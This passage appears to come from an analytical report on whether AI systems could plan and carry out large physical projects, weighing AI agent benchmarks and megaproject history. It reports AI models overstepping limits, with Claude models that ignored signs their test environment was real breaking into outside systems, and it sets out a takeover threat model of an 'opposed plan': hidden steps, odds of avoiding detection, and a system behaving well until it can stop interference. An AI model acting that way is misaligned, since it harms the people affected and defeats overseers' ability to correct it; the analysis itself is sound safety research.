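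In early 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the compiler, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking that number literally. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them.

METR added harder tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times were again estimates.

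The models did worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design tests of AI systems for its own research, and its staff found none good enough. The best attempt was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks like this, so it can't say how fast models are improving at them.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that METR's task lengths give a badly misleading picture of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks their own employees give to AI. At a success rate of 80%, he finds task lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times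 as long).

These minutes aren't directly comparable with METR's working week, because a horizon at 80% reliability is always shorter than one at 50%. Naam's comparison also relies on estimates derived from other benchmark scores, and some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible for anyone. Even if he has overstated the gap tenfold, agents doing real work can handle tasks only about a quarter to a third as long as the chart implies. The gap probably exists partly because METR's original tasks had answers a computer could check, unlike much office work.

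### Acting on a wrong picture of the situation

An agent can also do its task competently while mistaken about its environment. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

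Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The testers had started with the same mistaken belief, thinking the test was sealed off. The models carried on after finding evidence that contradicted their instructions, which is the behavior that matters for a long project. Automatic checking probably wouldn't have helped, because it would count breaking into a real computer as progress, just as it would a simulated one. The four incidents don't show how common this behavior is unless we also know how many tests ran normally.

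### Cheap retries and how far they go

The successful projects had a good deal in common.

| Project | Automatic check | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Test suites and comparison with GCC | The tests, and a way to split up the Linux task |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Proof checker | The theorem and a published proof |
| 123 software libraries | Proof checker | Existing fuzz tests, which defined what to prove |
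| Overnight optimisation | Nearly 17,000 tests | A review that rejected four changes of six |

Failure was also much cheaper than it was for the Soviet N1 Moon rocket, which flew only four times. Each session of work on the compiler cost about $10 on average, so the agents could waste hundreds of sessions without endangering the project.

Checking and retrying together make an unreliable agent far more useful. Suppose a project consists of 50 tasks that would each take an expert a week, and an agent has an independent 50% chance of getting a task right on each attempt. If a perfect automatic check catches every failure, the agent needs an average of two attempts per task, or about 100 in all. If nothing catches the failures and the agent tries each task once, the chance that all 50 are right is less than one in a quadrillion. Even if the agent's success rate were 95%, that chance would be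 only about 8%.

Retries don't help when the agent can't do the task at all, as when the model that wrote the compiler couldn't meet the 32-kilobyte limit. They also help less when each repair can break something else, which happened as the compiler grew.

These projects look more like solar farms than nuclear plants because they consist mostly of separate parts. The library proofs cover hundreds of separate programs, and a failed proof for one doesn't affect the others. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes another project with independent parts, in which Claude made more than 30 biology models run about four times as fast on average in just under four weeks. In the compiler project, Linux was the only task that came as a single piece, and the 16 agents got stuck on it until a person found a way to divide it.

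The projects are also tiny compared with megaprojects. A billion dollars, the usual threshold for a megaproject, would pay for 50,000 runs like the compiler's. None of the AI projects had to buy land, win over a parliament or keep its funding through a change of government. The compiler's agents didn't follow an overall plan. Each usually took up whatever problem seemed most obvious next, so the project is better evidence about AI carrying out work than about AI directing it.

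There is little evidence on AI directing physical construction or procurement. None of these projects put an agent in charge of a building site, a set of contractors or a large purchasing budget. The closest example is Anthropic's statement that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch, but designing a device is very different from running the factory that makes it. In biology, Anthropic is sponsoring a competition in which a laboratory will test more than 5,000 protein designs. Software can produce another design in minutes, but somebody still has to make the protein and test it.

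## Whether those conditions would help or hinder a plan directed by AI

AI has almost no record of running large physical projects, so anyone judging a plan directed by AI has to reason from how human plans turned out. How far that reasoning applies depends on whom the AI works for and who can stop it.

In a managed project, an institution such as a transport department owns the plan and uses AI to estimate, schedule and supervise the work. People approve the budget and can overrule the system. In an authorised build, a government or company gives AI the legal authority and money to direct a large programme itself, such as a national network of power stations and robot factories. In an opposed plan, an AI system pursues a goal that people would block if they understood it. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, 2022) suggests that an opposed plan might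 require setting up many companies to raise money, running successful political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories that nobody detects. Each of these would itself be a large project.

The table rates how easily each kind of plan could meet the checklist's conditions, compared with a human-led project of similar ambition. The ratings are based on judgement.

| Condition | Managed project | Authorised build | Opposed plan |
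|---|---|---|---|
| Many small units | Same | Easier | Easier in software |
| Repeating a large design | Same | Easier | Harder |
| Proven technology | Same | Same | Harder |
| Thorough preparation | Easier | Easier | Harder |
| Reserves of money | Easier | Easier | Harder |
| Reserves of time | Same | Same | Unclear |
| Early, clear feedback | Easier | Easier | Harder |
| Stable goals and clear authority | Same | Easier | Fixed goal, no authority |
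| Experienced team | Mixed | Mixed | Harder |
| Several routes at once | Easier on paper | Easier on paper | Mixed |

### Where AI could do better

Edinburgh's tram company had suitable rail uplifts available but left them out of its budget. An AI manager could compare every plan with the record of similar projects by default, and repeat the comparison whenever the plan changed. The size of the reserve would then be based on evidence, though someone would still have to fund it. The available records would limit how good the comparison could be. Flyvbjerg's database is closed, and using AI would not add cases to a class of only 46 railways.

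More accurate forecasts would remove only some of the causes of overruns. An AI system has no career that depends on winning approval, but a promoter can instruct it to write the most persuasive application possible, which brings back the incentive to mislead. A model that learned from decades of optimistic plans may also write optimistic ones. Even if the system were honest and unbiased, the chosen projects would still tend to overrun, because projects with underestimated costs are more likely to be chosen. In the example of five identical roads, halving the estimating errors would cut the winner's average overrun from 30% to about 13%.

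Preparation and experience depend partly on knowledge that nobody has written down. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may have to learn such knowledge separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. The designers of Queensland's hospital payroll, for example, needed to sit with a payroll clerk rather than read more documents. But once one copy of an AI system had learned such a lesson, its developers could pass it on to every other copy, which would help a dam owner who can't find people who have built dams.

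Copying also makes it easier to staff a large project. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. With that many copies, an AI manager could check every drawing and delivery against all the others. But the 16 agents that wrote the compiler got stuck when the work couldn't be divided, and more copies wouldn't have helped.

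Copies of one model are also likely to share misjudgements, which weakens the case for trying several routes at once. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one works. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that a shared misjudgement ruins all three, and that otherwise each has a 62.5% chance of working. Each route still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 76%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 80%. AI makes alternatives cheaper to design, but it wouldn't have made the Manhattan Project's second enrichment plant much cheaper to build.

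In a managed project, the institution has usually decided what to build before the AI starts work, so the AI can't replace a dam with a thousand small units. In an authorised build, the AI could choose modular designs. It could also keep the suppliers and the design of the whole plant the same from one site to the next, which American reactor builders didn't do. In either case, the AI could redraw a schedule minutes after a failed test. It could act on the new schedule itself in an authorised build, but in a managed project people would first have to approve the change and renegotiate contracts.

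Simulation gives early feedback wherever software can imitate the real thing. Barak and Edelman point out that engineers can test a bridge's stability before it is built. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last.

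### What faster thinking leaves unchanged

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that physical work would slow down even a very intelligent AI. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the same supplement, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, making it only 2.5 times as fast overall. Large projects work the same way. If a railway takes two years to design, three to get permits and five to build, an AI that designed it instantly would still need eight years to deliver it.

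*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The gap suggests that some of the delay is not physical, so an authorised build might shorten it. The scarcest robot parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output of two types of reducer would support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, even if robot makers bought all of it. An AI director could order more, but the suppliers would first have to expand.

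AI could draft a planning application overnight, but officials and residents would still need time to consider it and could still refuse. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026) says that a country's ability to mobilise rests on its economy, workforce, industry and political will, any of which can be the bottleneck. AI might relieve a shortage of workers without making the public any more willing to pay. Congress cancelled the Super Collider even though its magnets had passed an important test.

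Some important facts don't exist in any record. Until a reactor had made some plutonium, the scientists at Los Alamos couldn't measure how often its atoms split spontaneously, and a faster thinker would have had to wait for the same samples. Other facts exist only in people's heads. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* commented that a very capable AI could work out what it takes to make a chair, but might struggle to learn what each person would pay for one. Passenger forecasts depend on facts of this kind, and railways have attracted about a third fewer passengers than planners forecast.

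### What an opposed plan would lack

An AI system with an opposed plan would face all of these delays with fewer ways to deal with them. The Manhattan Project shows that a huge secret programme is possible, but it had the president's support, first claim on scarce materials and contractors who knew the government would pay. The AI system couldn't invite open bids, so it would probably pay more and have fewer suppliers. People couldn't report the plan's faults because they wouldn't know it existed, and a full-scale test like Trinity could reveal it. There is no set of similar AI plans from which to forecast the result.

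An AI system might also get only one chance. If its plan had 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going unnoticed, the chance of all 20 going unnoticed would be about 36%. If discovery ended only that attempt, ten independent attempts would give a 99% chance that at least one went entirely unnoticed. If people instead responded to the first discovery by shutting down every copy of the system, it could not try again, and the chance would stay at 36%. The effect of time is equally hard to judge. A system without a deadline could wait for a better opportunity, but its developers might replace it first.

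An AI system that already directed an authorised build would have much less trouble, because it would have factories, suppliers, a budget and people to help it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a dangerous system would get that far. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important work. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

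This would catch crude errors, but it is weaker protection against a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop people from interfering. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but consider it an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, partly by using other AI. If they are wrong, years of good performance would be poor evidence that the system was safe to put in charge.

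### The case that planning ahead would give AI little advantage

Barak and Edelman accept that future AI could be far better than people at many tasks, and that someone might build AI with long-term goals, but they doubt that superior intelligence helps much with long-range strategy. People can't judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until they have carried it out, whereas they can judge a bridge design or a piece of software on its merits before relying on it.

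The further ahead anyone looks, the more the outcome depends on events that nobody can predict. Advanced weather models are far better than simple rules for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast lengthens. Barak and Edelman think much the same is true of business and politics. An AI strategist could predict further ahead than a person, but beyond some point both would do no better than a rule of thumb.

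Barak and Edelman also argue that the relevant opponent is a human aided by AI. They imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing against one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. Both firms do excellent technical work, so the all-AI firm can gain an edge only through strategy, where extra intelligence helps least. People opposing a plan directed by AI would similarly have capable AI of their own. Barak and Edelman expected such AI to help people build far more software with mathematically proven security, and the proofs for 123 libraries in October 2026 are a step in that direction.

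Some of their evidence is weak. They cite cognitive test scores of Swedish men, in which chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. This suggests that companies don't choose leaders mainly for cognitive ability, but little can be inferred from it about a system whose ability is far outside the human range.

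They also expected long plans to be hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step plan will reach the end, so the system rarely gets useful feedback. Agents have since progressed to tasks that take a person about a week, which is much longer than they could manage in 2022 but still very short compared with the time it takes to build a railway.

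Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the spread of earlier technologies. Electricity brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons, even if the underlying models improve quickly.

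They also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A system can be very capable and still have little power if institutions don't grant it any. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, which a plan that faces opposition would often require. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are also sceptical of forecasts that advanced AI will simply do away with human institutions.

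This is a good argument against a rapid authorised build in peacetime. It is weaker for a country at war, where the government might give AI broad authority before there was much reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis.

### The case that AI could get around the delays

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would need fewer experiments. Sometimes existing data already contain the answer. Einstein's general relativity, for example, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before astronomers tested the theory during the eclipse of 1919. When a test is unavoidable, such a system could find a faster one, or run many cheap ones in parallel. It could also build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

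The plutonium crisis shows both the appeal and the drawback of this last idea. An implosion bomb would have worked with either kind of plutonium, so a planner who distrusted the early measurements could have chosen it from the start and avoided the crisis. But implosion was much harder than the gun design, and the design that suits every possibility is often the hardest to build.

One reply to Barak and Edelman is that the all-AI firm in their thought experiment might win by being larger, even without better strategy. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected instead that an AI system needs to find only one decisive strategy, while the sceptics have to rule out all of them. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares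 argue that human groups have repeatedly turned fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning into decisive ones.

Any such plan would need physical resources. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to start with humans' computers, factories and laboratories and use them to build its own. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation, describe a similar process for industry as a whole. In their account, AI first directs human workers, then robots that can build more robots, and finally machines that assemble materials atom by atom. They discuss the case that physical output could double every week, and whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage because they face fewer obstacles to building.

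Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more cautious version of this argument. He assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do, which he says current systems are not close to doing, and that technology otherwise stands still. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If machines replaced the workers, the economy could reinvest nearly everything. Binder calculates that output could then double about once a year, or in under two years after allowing for construction time. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double for the first time.

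He also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before labor became a bottleneck, because people freed from the other 19 could move to that task. If one country refused permits, he thinks another would probably grant them for the profits. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise rejects the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

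Binder's annual doubling is the fastest growth consistent with the tables, so it assumes that every factory costs what the tables imply. If the machines and buildings cost 40% more, a typical overrun for railways, each round of investment would buy less new capacity, and output would double in roughly 17 months instead of 12. If everything cost twice as much, output would still double in about two years. Ordinary overruns would therefore slow this growth without stopping it. A shortage of one essential part or a refusal of permits everywhere would do more damage.

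### How much of this rests on large projects

Neither Barak and Edelman nor Narayanan and Kapoor cite the record of megaprojects, so applying that record to AI extends their arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares cite one megaproject, the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA. It was supposed to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget after improved methods sped up the last stage. Yudkowsky and Soares extrapolate that AI would find such improvements more often. However, they chose a success to make their point, so the example can't show how often improved methods have this effect. The project was also unusually modular, because laboratories could read DNA in small pieces.

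Denain and Rivière draw most directly on evidence from wartime mobilisation. US production of fighter aircraft grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. Synthetic rubber grew from almost nothing into an industry in four years. In the most comparable cases, sudden demand made the annual growth factor 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

If demand for robots surged similarly at the end of 2027, this record suggests the world could be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière find 5 to 10 million plausible when they look instead at the factories and parts required. For megaprojects, forecasts based on similar cases are usually more pessimistic than those based on the details of the plan, but here they are more optimistic. Denain and Rivière's wartime cases are all surges that took place, so they may leave out attempts that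 stalled. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary human managers are in charge, so their figures show how fast people could expand production, not how much AI would add.

American military planners used tables like the ones in Binder's method after 1945 to study how quickly industry could remobilise for war. But the 2017 figures describe an economy that people ran, so applying them to one where machines have replaced all the workers is an extrapolation.

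### What carries over from human projects

Plans that overrun their budgets or schedules can still reach their goals. An authorised build that cost twice its budget could still leave a country with a vast number of robot factories. An opposed plan that took twice as long as expected could also succeed, although the delay would give people more time to discover it.

How much AI would improve the record depends on why human plans go wrong. AI may not share human planners' optimism, ambition and wish to win approval, but its plans will still face uncertainty and interdependence, which come from the work itself. Information technology overruns come mostly from a few extreme projects, so less biased estimates would help little. Rail projects overrun and miss their passenger forecasts much more regularly, so an honest AI forecaster could help more there. Researchers still disagree about how much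 of the error in rail forecasts comes from bias, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

An AI manager might contain faults better than people do, since it could keep a complete map of how a system's parts depend on one another, but it couldn't remove those dependencies. If hundreds of components need a database format that turns out to be wrong, they all still have to be changed.

The megaproject record may not apply at all to a plan made of small repeatable steps. If AI expanded an economy by building many solar panels and simple robots, solar farms would be a better reference class than nuclear plants. Copying software is even easier to repeat. But one design fault could affect every unit, and some goals, such as a Moon landing, still need many different systems to work at once. A plan that people would oppose might consist of thousands of harmless-looking steps and still depend on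 a final step that the AI could never rehearse. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says they haven't settled whether such a takeover would succeed.

Anyone who expects an AI system to fail at a complicated plan on its first try should have the same doubts about human plans for making AI safe. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". If he is right, developers must make a new technology work on the first full attempt, probably while racing each other. Their plans would meet few of the conditions on the checklist.

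*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the task to launching a space probe. Engineers could correct mistakes on Viking 1, a Mars lander, after launch, but if the correcting mechanism had failed, nobody could have gone to Mars to repair it. Developers who plan to correct an AI system after releasing it would face a similar problem if the system resisted correction.

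Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that there is only one attempt. They expect developers to learn from many less dangerous uses, and to add audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that limiting who can obtain powerful AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. This is an argument for having several routes that can fail independently. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing AI tools for collective decision-making now, so that they are in wide use before progress speeds up.

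Early tests are useful practice only if their results carry over to stronger systems. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a hypothetical builder of the first steam-powered vehicle, who can learn from earlier steam pumps but will die if the vehicle has a serious fault. The builder could learn a good deal about boilers and pistons from the pumps, but nothing about brakes, because pumps don't need them.
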